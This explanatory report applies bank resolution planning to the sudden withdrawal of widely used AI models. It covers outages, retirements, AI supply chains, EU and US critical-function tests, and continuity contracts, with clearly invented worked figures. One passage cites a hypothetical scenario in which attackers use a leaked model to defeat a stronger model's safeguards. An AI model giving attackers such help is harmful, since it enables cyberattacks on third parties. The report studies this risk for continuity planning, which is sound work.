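# Critical functions and operational continuity when widely used AI models are withdrawn

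## Bank failure, AI withdrawal and the terms used here

Resolution is the process by which a public authority manages a bank's failure so that essential services continue and losses fall on investors. Governments developed it after the 2008 financial crisis, when they found that a large bank's collapse would cut off services to people and firms who had no part in its losses. Artificial intelligence now poses a similar problem because many organisations depend on a small number of AI models for their daily work, and most of those models run on computers that somebody else controls. A developer or a government may have good reason to withdraw a model at short notice, for instance because it helps people carry out cyberattacks, and the work that depends on it may then stop. Planning for bank failure offers a method for that situation, which is to identify essential services in advance and arrange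 for them to continue.

### Lehman Brothers and the origin of resolution planning

Lehman Brothers, one of the four biggest investment banks in the United States, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. It had 209 registered subsidiaries, and its insolvency proceedings involved more than eighty jurisdictions, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014). Toronto Centre's *Resolution* (2020), a guide for financial supervisors, describes three options that authorities had at the time when such a bank was failing, all of them unattractive. They could look for a quick buyer, but few buyers are large enough, and the purchase creates an even larger bank. They could put in public money, but this puts taxpayers at risk and encourages other large banks to expect the same. Or they could let the bank go into ordinary liquidation. The US Treasury encouraged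 two banks to consider buying Lehman, but both talks failed and the government refused to put in public money, which left bankruptcy as the remaining option.

*The Orderly Liquidation of Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc.*, by the US agency that insures bank deposits and winds up failed banks (FDIC, 2011), describes how quickly the damage spread. The Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt. Investors treat such funds as almost equal to cash, and they asked for about $40 billion back from this one within two days. By the end of the week they had pulled roughly $310 billion out of US money market funds, 15% of the funds' assets. Lehman's own brokerage customers were affected more directly, because the company that settles US securities trades cancelled account transfers that were under way and reversed others. This trapped $468 million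 of customers' assets until a court order the following February.

PwC's *Joint Administrators' Proposals for Achieving the Purpose of Administration* (2008) describes what accountants found when they took over Lehman's main European company, in London. The American parent had managed nearly all the group's cash. At about 12.30 in the morning it told the London company that it would make no more payments, and by eight o'clock the company was insolvent. By then the accountants had had less than 24 hours' access to its people and records. Its bank accounts had stopped working, so they borrowed $100 million for salaries and other urgent costs. The British businesses used more than 2,000 computer applications, some of which ran in New York with support from programmers in India and Sweden. The system controlling entry to the London headquarters also ran in the United States. The parent complained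 of the reverse problem. Its lawyer told the bankruptcy court that "the flow of critical information has ceased", according to Gulf News' *Lehman seeks to contact European operations*.

People disagree about how much of the wider panic the bankruptcy itself caused. The Cleveland Fed's *How Well Does Bankruptcy Work When Large Financial Firms Fail* notes that defenders and critics of bankruptcy law both cite Lehman as evidence. The FDIC's view that a planned resolution would probably have steadied the markets is a judgement about events that never happened, and the FDIC was also explaining how its own new powers would have worked. The London evidence does not depend on what caused the panic. A large business lost its cash and access to some of its data overnight because it had shared its treasury and computers with a parent that failed.

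The international response came from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), formed in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation among the major economies. In October 2011 it adopted twelve principles, the Key Attributes, which G20 leaders endorsed a month later. Under the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2014), each country should have an authority that can take control of a failing firm, impose losses on its shareholders and creditors, and keep its vital services going. One of the authority's tools is a bridge institution, a temporary company that runs selected operations of the failed firm until a buyer appears or the authority winds them down. The authority can close any operations that are not critical.

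The services worth saving are the firm's critical functions, meaning services to outsiders that others could not quickly replace and whose sudden end would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Authorities identify them with a formal test. According to the Toronto Centre, early plans concentrated on these functions until planners saw that each one depended on other services, such as IT and transaction processing. A support activity, whether internal or bought in, is called a critical shared service if a critical function stops without it. Operational continuity means the arrangements that keep critical shared services available while a firm fails, is restructured or is wound down.

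The FSB's *Exploring cross sectoral interconnections in resolution planning* (2026) reports that basic resolution frameworks are largely in place for banks, insurers and market infrastructure. But Dominique Laboureix, who chairs the FSB's steering group on resolution, said in an October 2026 speech, *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, that only four of nineteen jurisdictions fully met the standard on funding. Laboureix also proposed using the idea of critical functions to look for weak points outside banking, and listed frontier AI models and shared technology providers among the things that can make an incident spread faster and further.

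### How an AI model reaches its users

Most people who use an AI model reach it through several companies. A developer trains the model. A cloud host supplies the computers that run it and often sells access to it. An application vendor connects its product to the model, usually by sending each request over the internet, and the final user sees only the product. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot in which one organisation provides the model, a second hosts it, and a third adds company information and safety filters before customers use it. Each organisation may see only part of this arrangement.

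*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest public map of these links, using more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar documents to connect about 9,700 organisations. Some of the chains run through intermediaries. One source document describes ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as reaching OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. Another describes IBM as renting models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, so the client depends on OpenAI although its contract is with IBM. The map omits private deals, and a recorded link shows only that one firm supplies another, not that the customer would be in trouble without that supply.

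Users often cannot tell which model they depend on. In March 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI tool for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying in its announcement that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a programmer found out by intercepting the tool's internet traffic and reading the model's name in it. Cursor then confirmed this and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). This single case doesn't show how common the problem is, but an office worker whose document software includes an assistant is much less likely to investigate than Cursor's customers, who are programmers.

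Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run them. Downloaded copies would still work if its developer, Moonshot, stopped offering the model. The developers of most leading American models keep the parameters private, so users have access only as long as the developer, or a host it has authorized, keeps serving the model.

### The kinds of lost access

A withdrawal is a deliberate end to access to an AI model, temporary or permanent, by its developer or on a government's order. An outage is an unplanned loss of access. The distinction matters more on the second day than in the first hour. Users see an error message at first in either case, but by the second day engineers may have repaired an outage, while nobody is trying to reverse a withdrawal.

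| Kind of loss | Who decides | Warning | Who loses access | Does access return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Nobody | None | Everyone who relies on the failed part | Yes, after repair |
| Scheduled retirement | Developer | Usually weeks or months | Everyone | Normally no, but a successor usually exists |
| Temporary suspension | Developer or government | Possibly none | Usually everyone | Perhaps, at an uncertain date |
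| Restriction | Developer or government | Possibly none | Some users, or all users for some features or uses | Depends on the cause |
| Permanent withdrawal for cause | Developer or government | Possibly none | Everyone | No |

Outages are the most familiar kind. On 20 October 2026, a failure at Google Cloud in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial firm Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions. Laboureix cited this outage in the same FSB speech. An application that reaches its AI model through one cloud host is exposed to the same kind of failure, although this one did not involve an AI model.

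Scheduled retirements are routine, and they show how users behave even when they have warning. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved an application off a model which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had retired. An estimated 82% of those changes came after the shutdown date. Among the late changes that two coders checked by hand, 40% were repairs to working products, but 45% looked like planned updates with no breakage mentioned. Public projects may also be less carefully run than a hospital's software. The share of late changes varied with the length of notice. Where Anthropic had given 60 to 114 days, 89% of changes were late. For one OpenAI service with a full year's notice, 13% were late, although moving off that service meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan.

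A suspension comes with no such date, so users have to decide whether to wait or to rebuild around something else, as users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to in June 2026. A restriction is narrower. The developer might cut off a group of suspected attackers, limit access to approved customers, or switch off one feature for everybody. In a staged withdrawal, the developer removes users, features or uses step by step instead of switching the model off for everyone at once.

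### One model, one provider, or AI models in general

A fallback is another model, ordinary software or a manual procedure that takes over when the usual model is unavailable. Whether it works depends on how much has been withdrawn.

If a single model disappears, the easiest fallback is another model from the same company. In Kim's data, programmers stayed with the same provider in around 70% of the changes that named a new model, added a second provider in 16%, and moved to a different provider in only 8%. Staying is a sensible response to the retirement of one model, but it gives no protection if the whole provider becomes unavailable, because its successor model would be unavailable too.

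The effect also depends on which company in the chain has failed. Cen and colleagues record that OpenAI distributes its models through more than one cloud, so if one host is lost, the model may still be available through another. If OpenAI itself ended access, every host would lose the model. A business that buys two competing products so that one can back up the other may find that both vendors send their requests to the same developer. Losing both products because that developer failed would be a correlated failure, which is the loss of several supposed alternatives at once because they share a cause or a supplier.

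In the widest loss, all AI models, or at least all those capable enough for the task, become unavailable. A weakness shared by many models could cause this. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which outsiders use a leaked model to defeat the safeguards on a more capable one (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving dangerous help). The developer shuts down the more capable model, and emergency meetings consider whether other companies must withdraw theirs or return to weaker versions. If all capable models were withdrawn, users could not switch to another AI supplier and would need conventional software or people who still know how to do the work. A loss on that scale seems much less likely than the retirement of one model, but it would be the hardest to improvise for.

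### Preserving the function, not the model

The comparison with banks is limited because a failed bank's services are usually safe to continue, while a withdrawn AI model may not be. When a bank fails, the trouble usually lies in its loans, investments or funding rather than its payment service, so customers come to no harm if the same staff run the same systems the next morning under a different owner. The Japanese bank Nomura bought Lehman's European equities business within two weeks, which secured some 2,400 jobs, and agreed to supply services back to the administrators, as PwC reported. Using a bridge institution also depends on the operation being safe to continue.

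If an AI model's safeguards no longer stop it from helping attackers, transferring it to a new operator keeps the service running but also preserves the danger. Even limiting access to a few trusted customers may be too risky. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, the developer considers this option but rejects it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It removes all access and helps customers switch to less capable systems or human operators, starting with safety-critical customers.

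The aim is therefore to preserve the user's function. For an insurer with a chatbot, that function is giving policyholders correct answers about their cover. Once the chatbot's model is withdrawn, an older model or a searchable page of answers might do this, or staff might do it by telephone, at greater cost and with longer waits.

The substitute will seldom be a perfect match. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, observes that people develop settled ways of working with a particular model, and these habits may not carry over to another model that can do the same tasks. Software may also need changes. In Kim's data, a simple application typically needed six added lines of code to change models, while one built on a specially trained version needed nearly 700 because the training had to be redone.

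Some withdrawals do not raise this difficulty. If a developer goes bankrupt or loses a contract dispute with its cloud host, the model is as safe as before, and moving it to another operator would be much like moving a failed bank's business to a bridge institution. A danger may also be confined to one feature that the developer can switch off. How closely the banking method applies therefore depends on the reason for the withdrawal.

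In another parallel with the period before 2008, a developer whose customers have no fallback will be tempted to leave a dangerous model running, just as a government that could not let a bank fail had to keep paying for it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that both decisions were fairly easy because hardly anyone relied on either system. As dependence grows, they expect customers, shareholders and possibly regulators to put more pressure on developers not to withdraw models.

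## How bank resolution rules identify critical functions

The main method for identifying a bank's critical functions comes from the FSB's *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), guidance written chiefly for authorities that oversee the world's largest banks. The FSB noted that parts of it may suit other sectors. The EU later wrote a version of the method into law. The United States uses a shorter test with a different scope.

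The FSB's formal definition of a critical function has two conditions. The bank must provide the function to people or firms outside its group, and a sudden failure to provide it would probably have a material impact on them, spread trouble to other firms, or undermine general confidence in the market. The harm must arise both because the function matters to the system and because the bank is important in providing it, so a vital service from a minor supplier does not qualify.

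Resolution planning is about harm to people outside the bank, so the FSB does not use "critical" as bankers often do, for whatever earns the most money or supports the brand. EU law has a separate name, "core business lines", for the activities that matter most to the bank's own revenue, profit or market value. A loss-making network of cash machines might be a critical function, while a lucrative business advising on mergers might only be a core business line.

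### The FSB's three steps

The authority begins with an impact assessment. It assumes that the function stops suddenly, then works out who would suffer, how badly and how soon. It looks at whether the customers are households, companies or other banks, whether they would notice the bank's distress in time to react, and which parts of their own operations would stop. It then traces the effects on the customers' suppliers and on other markets. A function generally does not qualify if the losses, however heavy, fall on a small number of firms and go no further.

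Harm can also reach firms that never dealt with the failed bank. Suppose a bank does much of the trading in a certain type of bond. If the bank fails, the bonds become harder to sell, their price drops, and firms that own a lot of them become weaker. The FSB would therefore treat the bank's trading as critical if other firms hold enough of the bonds for a collapse in that market to endanger them.

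The authority then carries out a supply-side analysis to judge whether other providers could take over. It counts the providers, looks at their market shares, and considers whether they are so alike that whatever caused one to fail would also strain the rest. It also considers whether a rival would want the business, and what staff, equipment and regulatory approvals it would need. Finally, it compares how long customers would take to move with how long they could wait before serious disruption began, and a service is hard to substitute if moving would take longer.

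The FSB adds that whether rivals can replace a failed bank depends on why it failed. Rivals that could easily absorb the customers of one badly run bank may be unable to do so in a general crisis. Customers could protect themselves by keeping a second provider ready, but the FSB accepts that this may cost too much for an unlikely event. It also suggests that authorities use the analysis to change the market before a bank fails. If they encourage new providers or common technical standards, customers can move more easily and each bank's function becomes less critical.

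Finally, the authority applies a firm-specific test, since a function that is critical at one bank may not be at another. It examines the bank's share of the whole market and of particular segments, such as a region or type of customer. It also examines which other functions the function relies on and what chain of events would interrupt it. For example, a bank in trouble might lose its stock exchange membership, leaving its customers unable to trade. The authority also considers whether an interruption would alarm people about the financial system generally, which the FSB calls a "systemic signal".

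The three steps place a function on a spectrum. Functions at one end are so basic that authorities need to preserve them in every scenario. Further along, whether to preserve a function may depend on market conditions at the time. Calling a function critical does not guarantee that the function and all the money tied up in it will be safe. The FSB warned that customers should not rely on a function more heavily because an authority has called it critical.

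### The five categories of function

An annex to the guidance sorts banking into five categories and describes what makes the functions in each more or less critical. The FSB offers these as starting points, and authorities still have to assess each bank.

| Category | What the bank does | More critical when | Less critical when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Holds money for people and non-financial firms | Customers need the money for daily payments | Customers have locked the money away for a long period |
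| Lending | Lends to people and non-financial firms | Borrowers are small firms with only one bank | Loans are standard products that other lenders also offer |
| Payments, clearing, custody and settlement | Moves money, completes trades and keeps securities for clients | Clients connect through complex, non-standard systems | Providers share technical standards |
| Wholesale funding | Lends to and borrows from other financial firms | Many financial firms have dealings with the bank | The funding is in a minor currency |
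| Capital markets | Helps clients issue and trade securities | Few firms quote prices for a security | Many firms can sell a new issue to investors |

Whether a bank's function is critical depends largely on timing. When a lender fails, a company with a five-year loan already has the money and feels no immediate effect, but a company that covers its wages with an overdraft may be in difficulty within days. A company planning to issue new shares can usually take the deal to another bank, and the delay does not normally harm anyone else.

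Standardisation makes a provider easier to replace because the new one has less to learn. In countries where lenders can all see the same credit scores, another bank can assess a consumer quickly. A small business is harder to take on because there may be little public information about its finances, and its existing bank knows it far better than other banks do.

### The EU and US definitions

Article 2(1)(35) of the EU's 2014 Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive defines critical functions as activities whose end would probably disrupt financial stability or "services that are essential to the real economy" (households and businesses outside finance) in at least one member state. The disruption has to result from the bank's size, market share, links with other firms, complexity or cross-border business, and authorities must pay particular attention to substitutability. *Critical Functions*,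 published by the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible for the largest banks in the euro area, quotes the definition in full and explains how the SRB applies it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/778* (2016) sets out the detailed criteria. It keeps the FSB's two conditions but reduces its three steps to two by making the bank's own importance part of the impact assessment. One indicator of impact is the number of customers for whom it is the only or main bank. The Commission treats a function as substitutable if others can replace it "in an acceptable manner and within a reasonable time frame" without wider damage. Besides a complete stop, the Commission counts it as disruption when customers no longer receive the service to a comparable extent and quality, unless the change is orderly. A payment service that still worked but took a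 week to deliver money might therefore count as disrupted.

The American term is "critical operations". *§ 243.2 Definitions*, in the US government's online collection of federal regulations (eCFR), defines these as operations whose failure or discontinuance "would pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". This definition differs from the EU's in four main ways.

The most important difference between the EU and US definitions is the kind of harm they cover. In the EU, a function can be critical because the real economy needs it, even if the financial system would survive its loss. The US definition mentions only financial stability. If a bank's failure left thousands of firms unable to pay their staff but threatened no other financial company, the EU could classify the lost service as a critical function, but US regulators would not classify it as a critical operation.

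EU law labels support services separately from critical functions, whereas the US definition puts an operation and its "associated services, functions and support" in a single category.

The EU definition includes substitutability, but the American one does not. The eCFR's *§ 381.3 Critical operations* addresses it less directly, by requiring many of the companies that file resolution plans to assess which markets they operate in, how much each market matters to US financial stability, and how significant the company is in it. A company with many capable rivals would presumably be less significant, but the rule doesn't list questions about how customers would move to a rival.

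Fourth, the US and EU rules cover different banks. The US rules apply to global systemically important banks, other banking groups with at least $250 billion in assets, and a few additional companies that regulators can designate. The EU rules can apply to a bank of any size if its failure cannot be managed adequately under national insolvency law.

### How the Single Resolution Board scores impact and substitutability

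The SRB introduced a common template for the test in 2017. It divides the FSB's five categories into 23 narrower functions, such as household deposits and lending to small and medium-sized businesses. The bank completes the template for each function, and a team from the SRB and the national authorities reviews the answers. The test covers the loss of one function at a time, and the SRB considers the damage from the whole bank's failure separately.

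To score impact, the bank uses two indicators of size, such as the number of clients and the value of their accounts, along with its market share and the likely effect in other countries. To score substitutability, it uses five indicators:

- its market share
- the number of competitors that could replace it
- the expected time for replacement
- the legal barriers to replacement
- the practical requirements for offering the service

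Market share appears on both sides, so a dominant bank tends to score higher on both.

The SRB then combines the two assessments in an indicative grid. "High" difficulty of substitution means customers could not readily get the service elsewhere.

| Impact | Low difficulty of substitution | Medium-low | Medium-high | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Rather not critical | Uncertain | Critical | Critical |
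| Medium-high | Rather not critical | Uncertain | Uncertain | Critical |
| Medium-low | Not critical | Rather not critical | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Low | Not critical | Not critical | Rather not critical | Rather not critical |

Only three of the sixteen combinations lead to a clear finding of "critical", and five are uncertain. The SRB has set no thresholds between grades and gives the indicators no fixed weights. It explains that authorities had little experience with the test and that Europe's banking markets vary too much for a single formula. The team must judge each case, and if the bank fails, the SRB looks again at the functions that were not clear-cut.

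The template leaves out whether other providers have an incentive to take over the function, which is one of the Commission's criteria. The SRB found this difficult to capture with an indicator. The omission matters because a rival may be able to serve a failed bank's customers but not want to, especially if they are unprofitable.

The SRB also disagrees with the FSB about deposit insurance. The FSB says a credible insurance scheme can make deposit-taking less critical, since it protects customers from losses and may give them their money quickly. The SRB ignores insurance when it scores impact, because a scheme repays depositors but does not take over the job of accepting and holding their money. The SRB's reasoning seems better for a test about continuity, although the FSB has a point where a scheme can promptly transfer accounts to another bank, since customers then keep the service as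 well as the money.

### A worked example

This example uses an imaginary bank and invented figures. The bank handles payments for 30% of the small businesses in one region and has 3% of the customers in a crowded national credit card market.

| Invented figures | Small-business payments in one region | Credit cards nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in the market | 40,000 firms | 10 million cardholders |
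| The bank's customers | 12,000 (30%) | 300,000 (3%) |
| Customers with no other provider | 10,800 | 60,000 |
| Other providers | 4 banks | 24 card issuers |
| New customers the others can accept | 200 per working day | 20,000 per working day |
| Time needed to move those with no other provider | 54 working days | 3 working days |
| Time customers can wait | About 5 working days | Several weeks |

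If the payment service stops, the 10,800 firms without another provider cannot pay their suppliers or staff. If each firm has ten employees, 108,000 people could miss their wages on the next payday. The firms' suppliers may then be late with their own bills. The impact is therefore severe and spreads beyond the bank's customers.

The other four banks would want the business, but they must check each firm's identity and connect its accounting software. Together they can accept 200 firms a day, so accepting everyone would take almost eleven weeks, and the firms can manage for only about one. The bank's 30% share also causes the backlog. If it had only 300 customers without another provider, its rivals could accept them all in two days. The function passes all three of the FSB's steps. On the SRB's grid, a team might grade the impact as high and the difficulty of substitution as medium-high,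 which gives a rating of "critical".

The card business has 25 times as many customers, but it is not critical. Four out of five cardholders have a card from another issuer and can use it the same day. The remaining 60,000 can pay with cash or a debit card for the few days it takes to get a new credit card. Other issuers can assess them using standard credit scores, and one might buy the whole card business. The bank has only 3% of the market, so its exit would not strain the other issuers. A team might grade the impact as medium-low and the difficulty of substitution as low, which results in a classification of "not critical".

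The payments result is less secure than it looks. If the team graded the impact medium-high instead of high, the grid would give "uncertain" from the same figures.

### What the test leaves to judgment

#### How long substitution may take

Neither the FSB nor the Commission specifies how many days count as a "reasonable" time. This is sensible for a test that has to cover both card payments and long-term loans, but the authority must then estimate how long customers can wait. In the example, the result depends on the limit of five working days. If suppliers and staff would accept payment eleven weeks late, the firms could all move in time and the function would be substitutable.

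Authorities also have to estimate the speed of substitution, often for a task that rivals have never had to perform. If the four banks simplified their checks and accepted 2,160 firms a day between them, they could finish in five days. If one of the four was also in trouble and the other three could accept only 150 a day between them, they would need 72 days. An authority that assumes an isolated failure will therefore identify fewer critical functions than one that assumes a wider crisis.

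#### How large a market to consider

Suppose the imaginary country has 400,000 small businesses. The bank's 12,000 payment customers are then 30% of the region's firms but only 3% of the country's, the same share it has in credit cards. The two functions would look equally unimportant if judged by national market share alone.

The SRB's 2017 approach treats the country as the relevant market by default. It allows a regional market in rare cases, but the reviewing team must show that the disruption would spread to the national level. In the example, the result would depend on whether the missed wages and unpaid bills caused serious damage outside the region.

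EU lawmakers have since moved towards the regional view. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/808* (2026) makes clear that the SRB can find a function critical even if its loss would cause disruption "only at regional level". A companion directive extends the change to national authorities. They should consider both national and regional disruption, according to the European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)*. Most of the package applies from 11 May 2028, according to the law firm Ashurst's *EU Resolution Framework Reform*. Lawmakers wanted the change partly because authorities had seldom used resolution for smaller banks. Governments had often handled those failures under national rules, sometimes with taxpayers' money.

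Defining the market as a smaller area makes local harm easier to see, but it also makes more banks look indispensable. The only bank in a village has 100% of the village's market, even if there are six others in the next town. The authority still has to judge how far customers can reasonably go for a substitute, and that distance is shorter for a shop that deposits cash every evening than for a firm that does all its banking online.

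#### Whether to trust the bank's own assessment

Banks make the first assessment in both the EU and the United States. They know their customers and systems best, but they also have an interest in the result. A bank may have a reason to identify more critical functions, because these make authorities more likely to choose resolution over ordinary insolvency, and authorities may spare some creditors from losses to keep the functions going. But critical functions also influence how much loss-absorbing funding a bank must hold, so a bank that wants to keep its costs down has a reason to identify fewer. Authorities therefore cannot correct the assessments by assuming that banks always overstate or always understate their critical functions.

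In the EU, the resolution authority makes the final decision on which functions are critical because, according to the Commission, it can see the whole market, while each bank sees mainly its own part. The SRB checks that a bank's overall conclusion follows from its scores, and investigates if it does not. It also compares the bank's answers with those of similar banks and with total market figures. These comparisons can reveal a bank that describes itself as easy to replace when its competitors say that nobody could enter their market, but they are less useful if every bank in the market makes the same mistake.

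US regulators leave more of the work to the company. An older version of the definition, reproduced by the legal reference site LegalFix, covered operations that were critical "in the view of the covered company" or that regulators had jointly directed it to include. The current definition no longer refers to the company's view, but the company still designs its own method for finding critical operations. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC must jointly review companies' operations at least once every six years, and they can add an operation that the company left out. The company may ask them to reconsider, but it cannot remove that operation from its plans without their agreement.

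If only the company identified the operation, it can withdraw the label by explaining its reasons in writing. It must normally keep the operation in any plan due within the next 12 months, which gives regulators time to object. Joint reviews are six years apart, so a bank that was easy to replace at one review might have lost most of its competitors by the next. In the meantime, regulators would depend largely on the bank to notice the change.

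## How banks must keep shared services running through failure

Once an authority has classed a bank's payment service as critical, the bank must be able to make payments on the Monday after it fails. To do that, it needs a working data centre, a valid software licence and staff who know what to do when a payment gets stuck. If it loses any of these, payments stop, even if the authority has covered the bank's entire shortfall.

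When authorities first assessed how easily they could resolve the world's largest banks, they found that many had not prepared to keep shared services running. Some banks could not show which parts of the group depended on which services. Some contracts let suppliers leave as soon as resolution began, even if the bank was paying its bills. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) issued guidance in response in 2016. It later added a note on digital services and reissued the guidance as *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024). The guidance deals mainly with routine support such as IT, personnel and transaction processing. The FSB considered the arrangements unsuitable for work that involves taking risks or making strategic judgements, such as some treasury work.

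### Mapping a function to everything it needs

The Single Resolution Board's *Operational Guidance on Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2025) explains how to draw up the map. It is not legally binding, but it describes what the SRB expects of the banks it would resolve.

The bank first divides its support work into services narrow enough to assess. "Finance" is too broad, so the bank might separate treasury from tax, and then cash management from collateral management. It then considers what would happen if each service stopped. A service, like a critical function, is judged partly by how easily it can be replaced. It is not critical if someone could replace it, at a comparable scope, quality and cost, before its loss harmed the function it supports.

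The SRB accepts a substitute that the bank would not choose in normal times if it is reasonable in a crisis. But a bank that calls a service replaceable may have to name the replacements in advance.

For each critical service, the bank records in a searchable catalogue which functions use it, which group companies provide and receive it, and which contracts, equipment and staff it needs. The bank also keeps a searchable store of contracts with at least 25 facts about each, including the notice period, the events that let the supplier end the contract early and the name of an alternative supplier. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects them to update these records at least once a year.

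The imaginary bank from the worked example might draw up this map for its small-business payments. The details are again invented.

| What the payments need | Who provides it | How the bank's failure could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment software | An outside supplier, through the parent company's licence | The licence may not cover a new owner |
| Data centre | A service company in the same group | The company may run out of cash if the bank pays late |
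| 40 payment specialists | The bank itself | They may leave for safer jobs |
| Access to the national payment system | A larger bank | The larger bank may refuse to deal with a failed one |

Most banks already have plans for fires, cyberattacks and IT failures, and the FSB suggests starting from those. These plans are not enough for resolution, because a bank normally keeps the same owner and structure after a fire, whereas a resolution authority may sell part of it and close the rest.

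### Three ways of providing a service

A bank can provide a service from a division of the regulated bank. The resolution authority usually has power over the bank, so it can make sure the work continues. Problems arise when the authority wants to sell part of the business, because departments that have always helped each other may have no written agreement or price for the work, and some of the staff may belong to a business that is about to close. Subsidiaries abroad may also doubt that the authority will protect their services.

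Many groups instead have a separate service company. It usually owns the equipment and software and charges the rest of the group under written agreements, which makes it easier to see who receives which services. It can also keep serving a business that the group has sold. However, most of its customers are in its own group, so their failure can leave it without income. If the company is unregulated or in another country, the authority may be unable to make it keep providing services. Lehman's administrators in London had a similar difficulty with applications that ran in New York.

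An outside supplier is less likely than one within the bank's group to run out of money when the bank fails, since it has other customers. Its contract is usually more detailed, and it can often expand or reduce the service as the bank changes. But the authority may have little or no power over the supplier, which might end the contract, change its terms or refuse to serve a buyer. If several banks own the supplier jointly, it may also be hard to tell who owns which equipment when one fails.

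Large banks tend to combine these models, and the FSB does not recommend one over the others. It also recognises that preparing for failure can make a bank worse at its everyday work. For example, separate IT systems for each region would make it easier to sell the business in one region, but they could be less efficient than a single system and create more operational risk.

### Contracts that continue after the bank fails

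The central rule is that a supplier should not be able to end a contract, or change its terms, merely because the bank has entered resolution. The bank must keep paying and meet its other obligations. The SRB expects contracts for critical services to have four features:

- The supplier may not end, suspend or change the service because of resolution or the restructuring that follows.
- The bank or the resolution authority can transfer the service to a new recipient.
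- The supplier helps with any transfer and, where necessary, continues the service on the same terms for a reasonable period, such as 24 months.
- A provider within the group can continue to serve a business that the group has sold, again for a period such as 24 months.

EU law already gives authorities powers to enforce much of this. For a contract under an EU country's law, the bank therefore usually has to show only that the supplier knows about those powers. Contracts under non-EU law need explicit terms because the EU powers might not apply to them. British law has a related protection. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026) says that the authority's order to write down a failing bank's capital does not count as a default.

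Some suppliers will refuse the terms, in which case the SRB expects the bank to look for another supplier or bring the work back into the group. If neither is possible and the service is important enough, the bank may have to set aside at least six months' payments. It should ask the supplier to commit formally to working through that period in return for payment in advance. The SRB thinks that, whatever the contract says, whether a supplier keeps working will probably depend on whether it expects to be paid.

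It is reasonable to expect that money in advance would reassure a supplier worried about unpaid bills. It would not address the concern of a developer that withdraws an AI model because people are using it for cyberattacks. The contract terms would not help either, since they only prevent a supplier from using the bank's failure as a reason to leave.

When part of a bank is transferred to a new owner, that owner may need to use the old group's systems for a time. A transitional service agreement is a temporary contract that gives it access to them. The PRA accepts that nobody can settle the exact terms in advance, because they depend on how the bank fails. It still expects the bank to have the necessary information ready, including which businesses share each service, what standard of service they receive and what it costs.

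Prices also need to be clear before a crisis. The PRA expects a bank to know its future charges or be able to calculate them, and the FSB says charges should not change solely because of resolution. Companies in the same group should charge each other what unconnected companies would. Otherwise a buyer cannot tell how much the business costs to run, and a service company that has been charging too little may not survive on its own.

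### Money, access and staff

Both the SRB and the PRA expect a group's service companies to have emergency funds that the rest of the group cannot use for other purposes. The SRB's minimum, which applies to unregulated service companies, is half of their annual fixed overheads, while the PRA's minimum is one-sixth.

Suppose a service company has fixed overheads of £24 million a year, all of them for services that count towards the minimum. It would need £12 million under the SRB's guidance and £4 million under the PRA's. If all its customers stopped paying, £12 million would cover its overheads for six months and £4 million for two months. If its income fell to half of its overheads, it would lose £1 million a month, so the same sums would last twelve months and four months. Both authorities expect banks to hold more than the minimum if their own analysis shows they need it, for instance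 because demand for the company's services would fall while its costs stayed the same.

A bank with enough money can still lose access to an asset it needs. A parent company often negotiates one software licence for the whole group, and a subsidiary may lose the right to use the software once it has a new owner. If a bank cannot show that it would keep access, the PRA may expect the company that receives the service to own or lease the asset itself.

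Staff are harder to secure because they can resign. The SRB expects banks to train possible replacements for key staff and to plan how they would persuade those staff to stay, for example through bonuses or agreements lasting at least 12 months. It generally discourages employment terms that automatically lengthen notice periods when resolution begins, because they could make it harder to reorganise the bank.

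When the Bank of England consulted banks before issuing its 2019 policy, several said that keeping a detailed list of critical jobs would be too burdensome. The Bank of England narrowed the list to jobs that were both significant and hard to fill, and let banks wait to update their succession plans until they were preparing for a possible resolution. This saves work in normal years, but it relies on a bank having some warning.

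### What the 2024 note adds on digital services

Banks buy more of their technology from outside suppliers than they did in 2016. The FSB reviewed its guidance in 2023 and concluded that it was still appropriate, so the 2024 note adds no new requirements and explains how to apply the guidance to digital services.

A supplier may depend on other companies that the bank has never dealt with. A firm that checks payments for fraud might rent computers from a cloud company, which in turn relies on a specialist to run part of its network. The FSB expects banks to include such subcontractors in their maps, but only those they know are essential. This keeps the task manageable, but it will not reveal a dependency that a supplier has kept quiet about, as Cursor did with the model behind Composer 2.

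Access to data can also be uncertain. A bank's records may be on computers it shares with other firms, possibly in another country, and it may be unclear who controls them once the bank is in resolution. The FSB wants banks to secure access through their contracts as far as possible.

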